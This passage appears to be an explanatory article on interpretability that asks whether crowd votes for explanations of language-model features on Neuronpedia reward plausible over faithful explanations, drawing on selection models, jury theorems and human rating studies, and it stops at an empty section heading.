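# Do votes on explanations of AI model internals reward plausibility over faithfulness?

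## Feature explanations, votes, and the difference between plausible and faithful

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, changes those lists layer by layer, and uses the result to predict what comes next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers stand for. They often pick out one small part of the model's internal activity, called a *feature*, and give it a short description, or *feature explanation*, such as "days of the week". Large models contain millions of features, and another language model writes the explanations for most of them. People have also written explanations and, on the website Neuronpedia, voted on which explanation of a feature is best.

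Votes show which explanation of a feature people found most convincing, but that explanation may still be wrong. No published study appears to have tested vote-ranked explanations inside the model, so most of the relevant evidence comes from related research on how people judge explanations and how accurate feature explanations prove when tested.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, several hundred long in a small model and several thousand long in a larger one. A *neuron* is one position in this list. A *direction* combines many positions, each with a fixed weight. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, treat both neurons and directions as features, while noting that the exact nature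 of features is "a hotly debated topic". In their framework, the model's list for a token is a vector v, which a function F converts into feature values. A feature's value is its *activation*, meaning how strongly the feature is present at that token. Because F has an inverse, each feature also has its own vector in the model's space, and a researcher can strengthen the feature while the model runs by adding more of that vector to v.

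Single neurons are hard to explain because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. An early Neuronpedia player gave the imaginary example of a neuron that responds both to the letter c in the middle of a word and to the names of towns near Berlin. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. No short phrase describes a polysemantic neuron well, and an explanation that covers only one of its meanings can look right to someone who has seen only examples of that meaning.

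A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the model's activity in order to pull the mixtures apart. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, a technical post from an interpretability company, describes it as essentially a two-layer network with a penalty that favours sparse activity in its middle layer. The encoder takes the model's vector z and computes a much longer vector h(z) in which almost every entry is zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild z from the few entries that are not zero. In the simplest version, training minimises

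‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖h(z)‖₁

where ẑ is the rebuilt vector. The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding, the other term penalises activity in the middle layer, and λ sets how much of one to trade for the other. Each entry of h(z) then serves as a feature, and the decoder holds a direction for each.

One SAE on Neuronpedia, trained on a single layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has 32,768 features. One feature, explained as "instances of the word 'vote' and related voting activities", is active on about four of every 100,000 tokens.

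### How people and models write the explanations

Explanations are normally based on *activating examples*, texts on which the feature is strongly active. Researchers run the model over a large collection of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and keep the passages where it is highest, sometimes adding a few with weaker activations. They then ask a language model to describe what these passages have in common. A person writing an explanation by hand does much the same, looking at the words marked as activating the feature and guessing the pattern.

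Researchers prompt language models for explanations in different ways. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, experimented with having the model list a few interesting tokens, search for a pattern, write down what the texts share, and list the tokens that the neuron makes more likely to come next before writing the explanation. One method used on Neuronpedia gives the model 24 tokens around the point of strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

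Different explainers can describe the same feature differently. On Neuronpedia, a feature of GPT-2 small (an early and much-studied OpenAI model) has two machine-written explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced "mentions of votes and voting", and the later GPT-4o mini produced "occurrences of the word 'vote.'" Both are reasonable and seem to describe the same idea, but they lead to different predictions. The sentence "she dropped her ballot in the box" fits the broad explanation but not the narrow one. If every passage on the screen contains the word "vote", a person rating the explanations can't tell from those passages which one fits the feature better.

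SAEs were supposed to produce features with one meaning each, but *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) reports that automatic explanations of SAE features still tend to be too broad and to overlook multiple meanings. A reader choosing between rival explanations is therefore often choosing between a broader and a narrower claim about the same examples, and can easily mistake the difference for one of style.

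### Voting in the Neuronpedia game

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built it as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI. Within weeks he turned it into a game for people with no technical background. The game presented one neuron at a time as a "puzzle", with the texts that activated it most strongly as the "clues". Any existing explanations appeared below the clues, and the player could vote for one, write a new one, or skip.

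Several design details affected what a vote meant. The default view left out who had written an explanation and how it had scored, so players could not tell GPT-4's explanations from other players' without switching to an advanced mode. The advanced mode also let players enter their own text and see whether the neuron responded. This is a real test of an explanation, but voters did not have to run it. Clicking on an explanation cast a vote and moved the player to the next neuron, and some early players voted by accident before Lin added a warning. Players could not downvote explanations. They earned a point for skipping as well as for voting, because Lin did not want to give anyone a reason to endorse a bad explanation. Some players asked for a way to record that no explanation fitted or that the neuron was a mess, which they could not do by skipping.

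Each new explanation also received an automatic score, which measured how well a language model could predict the neuron's activity from the explanation alone. Each score cost Lin about 24 cents, and at first he limited each player to three new explanations a day.

Two early players worried about confirmation bias. One wondered whether seeing other people's answers straight away would affect his or her own judgement. The other had begun to avoid looking at the existing explanation until he had formed a view, and suggested hiding it behind a click. Lin agreed that there was some risk, but he displayed existing answers to avoid duplicates. The site rejected only exact copies, so "banana" and "bananas" could both enter the list, cluttering it and splitting the votes. He thought software might eventually recognise a near-copy and count it as a vote for the original, which would have let players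 answer before seeing anyone else's wording. The players were worried about the text of earlier answers, but a visible vote count could also influence someone, even if they had thought of both explanations themselves.

By the time Lin released the full version of the game, players had written more than 3,000 explanations and checked more than 2,000 explanations in a separate verification mode, but had cast only somewhat more than 500 votes. That is about one vote for every six player-written explanations, and players were also voting on machine-written ones. With so few votes, most neurons would have had no meaningful ranking, so even a complete record of the game's votes would be weak evidence about which explanations would win if many people voted.

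### What votes do on the site now

The game ended in early 2024. By then users had submitted over 10,000 explanations, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But he had come to think that the game served one narrow research question, and he and the researcher Joseph Bloom rebuilt the site to host SAE research. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that introduced the new version, reports more than 600,000 feature pages and concedes that the explanations, now written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, were "not currently amazing". Its list of collaboration tools includes bookmarks, shared lists and comments, but not voting. The post also warns that the top activating examples can mislead, and offers live testing on new text as the remedy.

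Machine-written explanations then far outnumbered the human ones. By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million explanations, compared with 10,000 from the game.

Neuronpedia still lets users vote for explanations and add their own, according to *SAE Features*, a page of the site's documentation, which adds that some explanations also carry a score of up to 100. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) says the site may publicly credit users for their contributions, including votes, and prohibits attempts to abuse the voting system. Neither document gives votes any other role, such as ordering a feature's explanations, choosing the one that appears in search results, or removing a bad one. The tools that Neuronpedia's *Introduction* presents to newcomers include steering, circuit tracing and several newer methods, but not voting.

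A typical feature page shows one explanation, the name of the model that wrote it, and a note that a bot requested it. A user who dislikes the explanation can press a button to have a different model write another. On one Neuronpedia page, the existing explanation of a feature in Google's Gemma 2 27B was "explaining observed phenomena". A user then asked OpenAI's o4-mini for another, and it described the feature as active on verbs that introduce explanations, such as "explain" and "describe". The page shows both explanations, one above the other, and doesn't use upvotes to choose between them.

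Votes on Neuronpedia are optional and, as far as the documentation goes, advisory, so they don't push popular explanations above accurate ones. The early game came close to a *vote-ranked* list, in which explanations appear in order of how many people chose them, and any platform could adopt one. The choice of explanation still matters on Neuronpedia because people can search over 50 million features by the meaning of their explanation text. A researcher looking for features about deception will find the ones whose explanations mention it, whether or not the features have much to do with it.

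### Plausibility and faithfulness

The terms *plausibility* and *faithfulness* come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a system trained on human-written explanations to justify each of a model's decisions. Its justifications will read well because the training rewards that, but nothing in the training ties them to how the model reached its decisions.

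Jacovi and Goldberg regard confusing plausibility with faithfulness as dangerous. Suppose a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge would trust it without good reason. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its predictions.

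From this they draw the strict rule that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's judgement of how good an explanation is. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. If the rule is applied in full, any vote measures only plausibility.

Feature explanations differ slightly from the explanations of model decisions that Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about, where the reader usually has only the explanation and the decision. A Neuronpedia player also saw the activating examples, which are a partial record of the model's behaviour. If "names of towns" was offered for a neuron that was active on verbs, the player could use the examples to reject it. Such a vote still measures plausibility, but it is informed by some evidence about the model. How close that brings it to faithfulness depends on which evidence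 the player saw.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a search for counterexamples will always succeed. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use or range of inputs. This approach suits features well, because an explanation such as "Mentions of votes and voting" might be accurate for the passages where a feature is most active and poor for the many where it is weakly active.

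### Faithful to what goes in, or to what comes out

An explanation of a feature can be faithful in one way but not in another. It has *input faithfulness* if it correctly states which texts activate the feature, and *output faithfulness* if it correctly states how the feature changes what the model writes.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature whose effect on the model's output differs from what its activating inputs suggest. The feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but when the researchers amplify it, the output moves towards the concept of war. The inputs and outputs together, but neither alone, suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

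Their tests serve as working definitions of the two terms. For the input side, a language model reads the explanation and writes some sentences that should activate the feature and some that should not. The researchers run all of them through the model under study and record the feature's highest activation in each sentence. The explanation passes if the average for the first group is higher than the average for the second. This standard is lenient, so two explanations of quite different breadth could both meet it.

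For the output side, the researchers use an *intervention*, which means changing a feature's value inside the running model and observing the effect. They hold the feature at a high value while the model continues neutral openings such as "I think", and do the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model then compares the explanation with the three sets of text and picks the set that matches. The explanation passes if the pick is correct, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

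People might submit three different explanations for the business-and-war feature. "Competition in business and finance" describes the input accurately but omits the effect. "War" captures the effect but misdescribes the input, since few of the activating texts concern armed conflict. "Pushes towards the idea of war when the text is about business rivalry" covers both, but it is longer and sounds a little far-fetched. A voter who saw only the activating texts would have good reason to choose the business explanation and no evidence for the other two.

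## Three views of what votes select for

The claim that votes reward plausibility over faithfulness could mean at least three things. Voters might ignore faithfulness, so the winning explanation is about as accurate as one drawn at random from the list. They might respond to both qualities but choose the more plausible explanation when the two conflict. Or the winner might tend to be less accurate than a random draw.

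A researcher who relies on the top-voted explanation needs to know which of these views is true. If voters ignore faithfulness, the ranking doesn't show which explanations describe the feature accurately, though it may still favor readable ones. If voters tend to choose plausibility when it conflicts with faithfulness, the top explanation is more faithful than average but often not the most faithful on the list. If votes favor less faithful explanations, the researcher would do better to pick one at random.

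### A model of the vote

A small model shows what each claim requires. Suppose that every candidate explanation of a feature has a plausibility P and a faithfulness F. Both follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The explanation with the highest appeal wins the vote, where

appeal = a × P + b × F

and the weights a and b express how much voters care about each quality. To begin with, P and F are independent, so a convincing explanation is no more and no less likely than a dull one to be accurate.

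The most appealing of ten candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in appeal. If voters give plausibility a weight of a and faithfulness a weight of b, the winner's average plausibility is 1.54 × a/√(a² + b²), and its average faithfulness is 1.54 × b/√(a² + b²). If plausibility has three times the weight of faithfulness (a = 3b), the winner averages 1.46 in plausibility and 0.49 in faithfulness. Someone who could see faithfulness directly and chose on that alone would pick explanations that average 1.54 in faithfulness.

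Voters who strongly prefer a good story therefore still do better than a random draw, which averages 0, but not by much. A person who drew only two of the ten at random, and could tell which was more faithful, would average 0.56.

The picture changes if P and F are related. With a correlation of ρ between them, the winner's average faithfulness becomes

1.54 × (b + aρ)/√(a² + b² + 2abρ)

which falls below zero only when ρ is less than −b/a. For voters with a = 3b, the correlation would have to be below −1/3.

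| What voters weigh | Correlation of P and F | Winner's plausibility | Winner's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility only | 0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Plausibility three times as much | 0 | 1.46 | 0.49 |
| Both equally | 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Plausibility three times as much | +0.5 | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| Plausibility three times as much | −0.5 | 1.45 | −0.29 |

Voters' preference for plausible explanations therefore makes voting harmful only if the more plausible explanations of a given feature tend to be less accurate, and by enough to outweigh any attention voters pay to accuracy. No published study appears to have estimated a, b or ρ for feature explanations, and the figures above are only illustrative.

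### Votes favour the better story

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader. People understand and trust explanations that fit their expectations. Herman argued that when those expectations are wrong, human evaluation will at some point reward an explanation for matching them, even as it becomes less faithful. Herman expected the effect to grow over time, because researchers publish and imitate the methods that people rate highest.

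Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that whoever supplies an explanation may want to persuade, while the person receiving it may want something else. They conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. In a voting game, players who write explanations to win votes could similarly have different aims from researchers who want to know what the feature does.

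Some convincing explanations of image classifiers have carried little information. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) review the history of saliency maps, heatmaps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. They discuss a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a network's learned parameters and found that many saliency methods still drew nearly the same map. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that has no access to the network. Edges stand out to people, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected anything in the model.

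None of these authors was writing about votes on feature explanations. The argument that such votes favour the more plausible explanation is reconstructed from what they say about human judgement in general. It also has to account for the activating examples that voters see, which someone looking at a saliency map does not have. Some of Neuronpedia's players did use them. In the thread where Lin launched the game, one player rejected the machine-written explanation "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings" because it didn't fit the examples at all. Another advised that many neurons respond to specific keywords or turns of phrase, not to the vague topics that most machine-written explanations named. These are only two players, but their comments are hard to reconcile with the claim that voters ignore faithfulness.

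The claim that voting does harm has some theoretical support but little empirical support. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that the drive to make language models' explanations of their own answers more plausible "may come at the cost of diminishing their faithfulness". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that high plausibility can hide unfaithfulness, and cites experiments in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Neither point establishes that plausible explanations are less faithful on average, because some persuasive explanations can be wrong even if persuasive explanations are more accurate overall.

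*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, measured plausibility and faithfulness directly and found them positively correlated on both of its datasets, though it urges caution because the sample was small. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of models' explanations on six aspects, such as clarity. The paper measured faithfulness with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found no dependable relation in image models. Two training methods improved the plausibility of explanations and, less consistently, their fidelity. A third made the model attend more to the main object in the picture but lowered fidelity.

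Both results compare models or training methods, so they have limited bearing on votes. A better model may write explanations that are both clearer and more accurate, which would produce a positive correlation across models. Voters compare explanations of a single feature, where clarity and accuracy could be related differently. For example, if a neuron responds to two unrelated things, an accurate explanation has to list both, which makes it more awkward than an incomplete explanation that names only one. The way players choose what to submit could also create a negative correlation. If they submit only explanations that seem accurate or catchy, the dull explanations that voters see will mostly be accurate, and the inaccurate ones will mostly be catchy. This argument is also a reconstruction, and it would apply less to machine-written explanations that a site publishes unfiltered.

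### A crowd searches widely and its errors cancel

Another player in the launch thread called the collective intelligence of the masses "a terribly underused resource" and hoped that Neuronpedia would repeat the success of Foldit, a game in which the public solves protein-folding puzzles. The first argument for this hope is that many people will think of explanations that a few experts or a single language model would miss. The second is that when many people judge the results, their individual mistakes will cancel out.

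The best evidence for wide search comes from Eterna, a game about RNA, a chain-like molecule whose sequence of units determines how it folds. Players change the units to design a chain that should fold into a target shape. The Scientist's *Gamers Solve RNA Structures* describes the project, which had more than 37,000 participants. Each week the players voted for the best designs, and a laboratory made the top eight and checked how they folded. The players drew design rules from the results, and those rules helped produce an algorithm that predicted folding more accurately than earlier ones. Rowles (2013), in *Power to the people*, interviewed some of the leading players, none of whom had any higher-level scientific education. One repeated another player's explanation of their advantage over scientists: "we have no idea what should work so we try everything".

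The Neuronpedia game also showed a sign of success. Over half of the explanations that players wrote during its trial period had higher automatic scores than GPT-4's. But this is evidence about writing explanations, not voting on them. Eterna's results don't isolate the effect of voting either. If the laboratory makes only the eight winning designs, nobody can tell whether eight random designs would have folded just as well.

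In the selection model, adding candidates makes the winner more faithful on average, even when voters mostly care about plausibility. With a = 3b as before, going from ten candidates to a hundred raises the winner's average faithfulness from 0.49 to 0.79. The average for the most faithful candidate rises more, from 1.54 to 2.51. More authors would therefore give researchers a more faithful top explanation, but it would fall further short of the most faithful one available.

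The argument that errors cancel goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and the voters are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

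Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. For eleven voters the same calculation adds up the chances of six or more being right:

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from eleven. With 101 voters the figure is about 98%. The theorem works just as strongly in reverse. Eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time reach the correct majority only about 25% of the time, and 101 such voters only about 2% of the time.

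People shown good evidence about a simple question could easily be right more than half the time, but independence is harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't make them statistically independent, because they may share evidence, concepts and habits of thought. If misleading evidence causes one voter to go wrong, others probably will too.

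Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out what follows. They give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. Adding jurors makes it more likely that the majority will interpret the hair as a sensible observer would, but does nothing to make the hair less misleading. Let q be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and M the probability that a majority interprets it properly. In the simplest case, where q is the same for guilty and innocent defendants, the majority is right with probability

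q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

The second term covers juries that misread misleading evidence and reach the truth by accident. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the expression approaches q, so even a unanimous vote by a huge jury may leave reasonable doubt. If the evidence is sound 70% of the time and each juror interprets it properly 60% of the time, a majority of eleven jurors is right about 60% of the time, and adding jurors can't raise that above 70%.

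Neuronpedia's players were in the same position as these jurors, because everyone who opened a neuron's puzzle page saw the same top activating texts. Published rating experiments have often had the same limitation. According to *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, earlier human studies asked only whether an explanation matched the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly.

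A neuron might respond both to the letter c in the middle of a word and to towns near Berlin, while all the texts on the page are about towns. Players choose between "names of towns near Berlin" and a longer explanation that covers both. A sensible reader of those texts picks the shorter, incomplete explanation. If each player reads the texts sensibly 60% of the time, each is right about the neuron only 40% of the time, and a majority of eleven players will pick the better explanation in about 25% of votes. More careful players would do worse. If they read the texts sensibly 80% of the time, the majority would be right in about one vote in a hundred.

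Voters could still be right about most features and consistently wrong about those whose strongest examples are unrepresentative. In the jury model, good reasoning can also lead a group to the wrong answer, even when its members have no preference for appealing explanations.

Averaging votes would not remove a shared taste for plausible explanations either. Suppose each voter in the selection model also has private preferences as strong as the shared taste for plausibility. The explanation one voter picks from ten candidates then has an average faithfulness of only 0.35. Combining the votes of many independent voters cancels out their private preferences and raises the average to 0.49, but no higher, because all the voters have the same taste for plausibility.

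Condorcet also simplifies by assuming only two options. On a longer list, near-identical explanations can split the votes of people who agree and let a worse explanation win. Lin thought the site would eventually need ranked-choice voting or a way to select several explanations at once.

### Votes propose and tests decide

Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for building understanding, and they would prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one if the two were otherwise equal. But they object to intuition that nobody checks. They think researchers should use intuition to form hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. On this approach, an explanation with many votes would be a good hypothesis to test next.

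*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that intervention should be the deciding test. The paper compares it with a reconstruction test, which checks whether a description holds enough information to recover the model's internal state. Three different explanations of a state can all pass that test because it doesn't check their predictions. Intervention distinguishes them because only one correctly predicts what the model will do when researchers alter the state. Votes based on activating examples have a similar weakness when two explanations fit the examples equally well but imply different effects on the model's output.

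A player in the Neuronpedia launch thread suggested a similar division of labour, in which the site could save money by scoring explanations only after users had voted them up. Lin liked the idea but thought it premature, because most explanations had few or no votes and he couldn't set a sensible threshold. Another player proposed nearly the opposite, with the site automatically scoring the first ten or twenty explanations and using votes to decide whether to score the rest. Neither proposal involved an intervention, since the automatic scores tested only predictions of a neuron's activity. Eterna came closer, because its laboratory tests could show that a popular design did not fold as its author intended.

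The selection model gives a rough estimate of how much a shortlist helps. If voters with a = 3b reduce ten candidates to three, and a perfect test of faithfulness then identifies the best of those, the chosen explanation's faithfulness averages about 1.15, compared with 0.49 for the vote alone and 0.85 for testing three random candidates. The vote is useful here even though it measures faithfulness poorly. But if plausible explanations tend strongly to be unfaithful, the shortlist would leave out the best candidates, and testing three at random would work better.

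Herman suggested the reverse order for explanations that are themselves simple models. The explainer first builds the most accurate explanation, then adapts it to the reader. A platform could copy this by testing every candidate and letting people vote among those that pass. If the test kept the three most faithful of ten, the winner would again average about 1.15 in faithfulness. The platform would have to run ten tests instead of three, but it would be safer against a crowd that prefers the wrong explanations.

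Both arrangements depend on the test being reliable. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, agree that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, and add that they must be reproducible and predictive. But they find that current interventions often fall short of that standard. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may seem to cause the same behaviour. If a test is this unreliable, a popular explanation may fail it without being wrong.

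### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that experiments could measure. One is how much weight people give to accuracy when they judge an explanation alone. Rating studies can estimate this by comparing people's choices with how the feature behaves. Those who expect votes to favour the more plausible explanation would predict a small weight, and those who trust the crowd would predict a larger one.

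For votes to do harm, the more plausible explanations of a given feature would also have to be the less faithful ones. Measuring this requires collecting several explanations for each of many features, rating their plausibility, and separately testing their faithfulness. Correlations across different models can't replace this measurement.

The jury argument depends on how often the examples on the page mislead a careful reader, whether a wider sample of texts would correct the error, and how much voters can see of one another's choices. Herding experiments test whether people repeat earlier votes when they can see the counts. If they do, even a large total would contain few independent judgements.

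For those who want tests to decide, the main uncertainty is whether interventions on features give stable results, and whether those results favor different explanations from the ones people would have chosen anyway. A platform could skip most tests if popular explanations nearly always passed them, but if they often failed, a high vote count would be a poor reason to believe an explanation.

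## Whether people rating alone favour accurate explanations

A few research groups have measured both how highly people rate an explanation and how well it lets someone predict the model's behaviour. The second measure, called *simulatability*, is a practical stand-in for faithfulness, on the assumption that a reader who has been told correctly how a model works should be able to predict what it will do next. Participants rated the explanations without seeing anyone else's ratings, so herding can't have affected the results. Nearly all the experiments concern explanations of a model's answers, not of its internal features.

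### Plausible explanations of answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from GPT-4 to show how an explanation can be sensible and factually sound and still give a wrong picture of the model. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who accepted this explanation would expect GPT-4 to say the same about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

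They collected four explanations for each of a set of yes/no questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote one by reasoning before answering and another by justifying the answer afterwards. Language models then wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Human readers decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up, which it did about 59% of the time, and the researchers compared the implied answers with the model's real ones:

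predictive accuracy = (implied answers that match the model's) / (all implied answers)

The average was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. To check that the measure could detect a bad explanation, Chen and colleagues also made the models justify the answer they had not chosen. Predictive accuracy fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Other people rated how plausible each explanation was. The researchers correlated these ratings with predictive accuracy across the four explanations of each question, then averaged over the questions. The average correlation was +0.012 by Pearson's measure, which uses the values, and +0.021 by Spearman's, which uses only their order. Both measures run from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no correlation, so the ratings gave almost no indication of which of the four explanations best predicted the model.

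Different raters' judgements correlated with one another at 0.388 (Pearson) and 0.376 (Spearman), so random rating does not explain the near-zero correlation with predictive accuracy. The raters were responding to something in common other than predictive accuracy.

Chen and colleagues conclude that noise can't account for the weak correlation. That is safer to say of the ratings than of the predictions, since each explanation had only about six usable follow-ups. If an explanation's true accuracy is 80%, a score based on six questions will typically be off by 16 percentage points, which is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four sources. A standard correction shows how much this could matter:

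observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of predictions)

If the true accuracy of rival explanations varies by about 10 points, the reliability of the predictions is about 0.27. The reliability of the ratings is 0.388, and the square root of the product of the two is 0.32. Dividing the observed correlation of +0.012 by 0.32 would give a true correlation of about 0.04, which is still tiny.

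Having only four explanations per question also adds uncertainty. A correlation across four items can vary widely by chance, and it can't be calculated for a question on which all four get the same rating. Even averaged over 400 questions, the result would have a margin of error of about ±0.06, or nearly ±0.2 after the correction for noise. In the selection model, the winner of ten candidates has an average faithfulness of 1.54 times the correlation between appeal and faithfulness. That average would be 0.06 if the true correlation were 0.04, and 0.31 if it were 0.2. The experiment therefore suggests that the ratings were a poor guide to faithfulness, though they may have been a modestly useful one.

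The four explanations were also similar in quality, with average accuracies from 76.8% to 83.9%. A list that anyone can add to will contain some much worse entries, and people may be good at rejecting those. If the deliberately wrong justifications had been among the choices, raters would probably have marked them down and the correlation would have risen. But comparing rival explanations of the same question is what voters do, and it avoids the problem with correlations across different models.

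A larger limitation is that the raters judged whether an explanation justified the correct answer, not whether it described the model. Their instructions gave them the correct answer to each question and told them to look for clear, factually correct reasoning. In one example exchange from the researchers' prompts, the answer is that an Asian black bear can use chopsticks, because omnivores can. A rater following the instructions would reject this explanation. But if the model also answers that pigs can use chopsticks, the explanation has predicted that answer correctly. Neuronpedia's players, by contrast, were trying to work out what a neuron did, so the near-zero correlation may understate how much attention the players paid to accuracy.

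### Ratings of how well an explanation shows the model's reasons

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The students answered on a seven-point scale and were told to ignore whether the system's prediction was right. They gave 2,166 responses over 39 sessions.

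The systems predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tested five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the words or facts that most affected the prediction, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction. Decision Boundary shows a short series of edits that would reverse the prediction, and Prototype shows the most similar example the system has stored. Composite combines the other four.

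Students predicted the system's output first without explanations and then with them. In one version of the test, they saw a case with an explanation of the system's prediction, and had to predict the output for an altered copy of the case. In one example, the system classed the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered review began "Mostly just bothers", and the system still classed it as positive. Three of six responses predicted this correctly before the students saw a LIME or Prototype explanation, and five of six did afterwards.

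| Method | Rating, film reviews | Change in accuracy (points) | Rating, incomes | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

On the income task, students rated LIME highest and it helped them most, but Composite, which they rated second, hardly helped. The margins of error on the changes are 9 to 13 points either way, and only LIME's effect on the income task is clearly above zero, so the order of the methods by how much they helped is uncertain.

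Hase and Bansal also checked whether students were more likely to make the right prediction from explanations they rated highly, and found no evidence that they were. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. They note that this doesn't prove there is no association. At the upper end of those ranges, students would make about 15 more correct predictions in a hundred from explanations rated 6 than from those rated 3, a difference large enough to be useful to a voting site. The students also rated explanations of different cases rather than rival explanations of the same case, so a poorly rated explanation might have belonged to a case that was hard to predict.

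More recently, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled accuracy directly. Its 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. For some participants the mark was in the right place, and for others the researchers had shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

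Participants correctly predicted 69% of the answers with fully correct heatmaps, but only 52.5% with 55% overlap, little better than chance. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked also fell, from 59% to 37%. So ratings did respond to accuracy, at least among people who had just had 20 chances to see the explanations succeed or fail. That counts against the view that people ignore faithfulness altogether.

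Ratings were a much worse guide to who had understood. Across the whole experiment, no rating correlated above 0.24 with participants' success at prediction. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.43 among people with fully correct heatmaps and mostly close to zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues treat this part of the analysis as exploratory. If the pattern holds up, ratings are least informative when the explanations are flawed, which is when a voting site would most need them. But each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality, and people who could compare a good one with a bad one might have judged them better.

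Being able to experiment with a model doesn't always help people either. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let people edit hotel reviews and watch how a model's verdict changed, much as Neuronpedia's advanced mode lets players try their own text. None of the explanations tested made people better at predicting the model's verdicts. Participants still made a large share of their edits to the words that the explanations highlighted, so they were paying attention to the explanations. The experiment did not collect ratings.

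### Explanations that do help prediction

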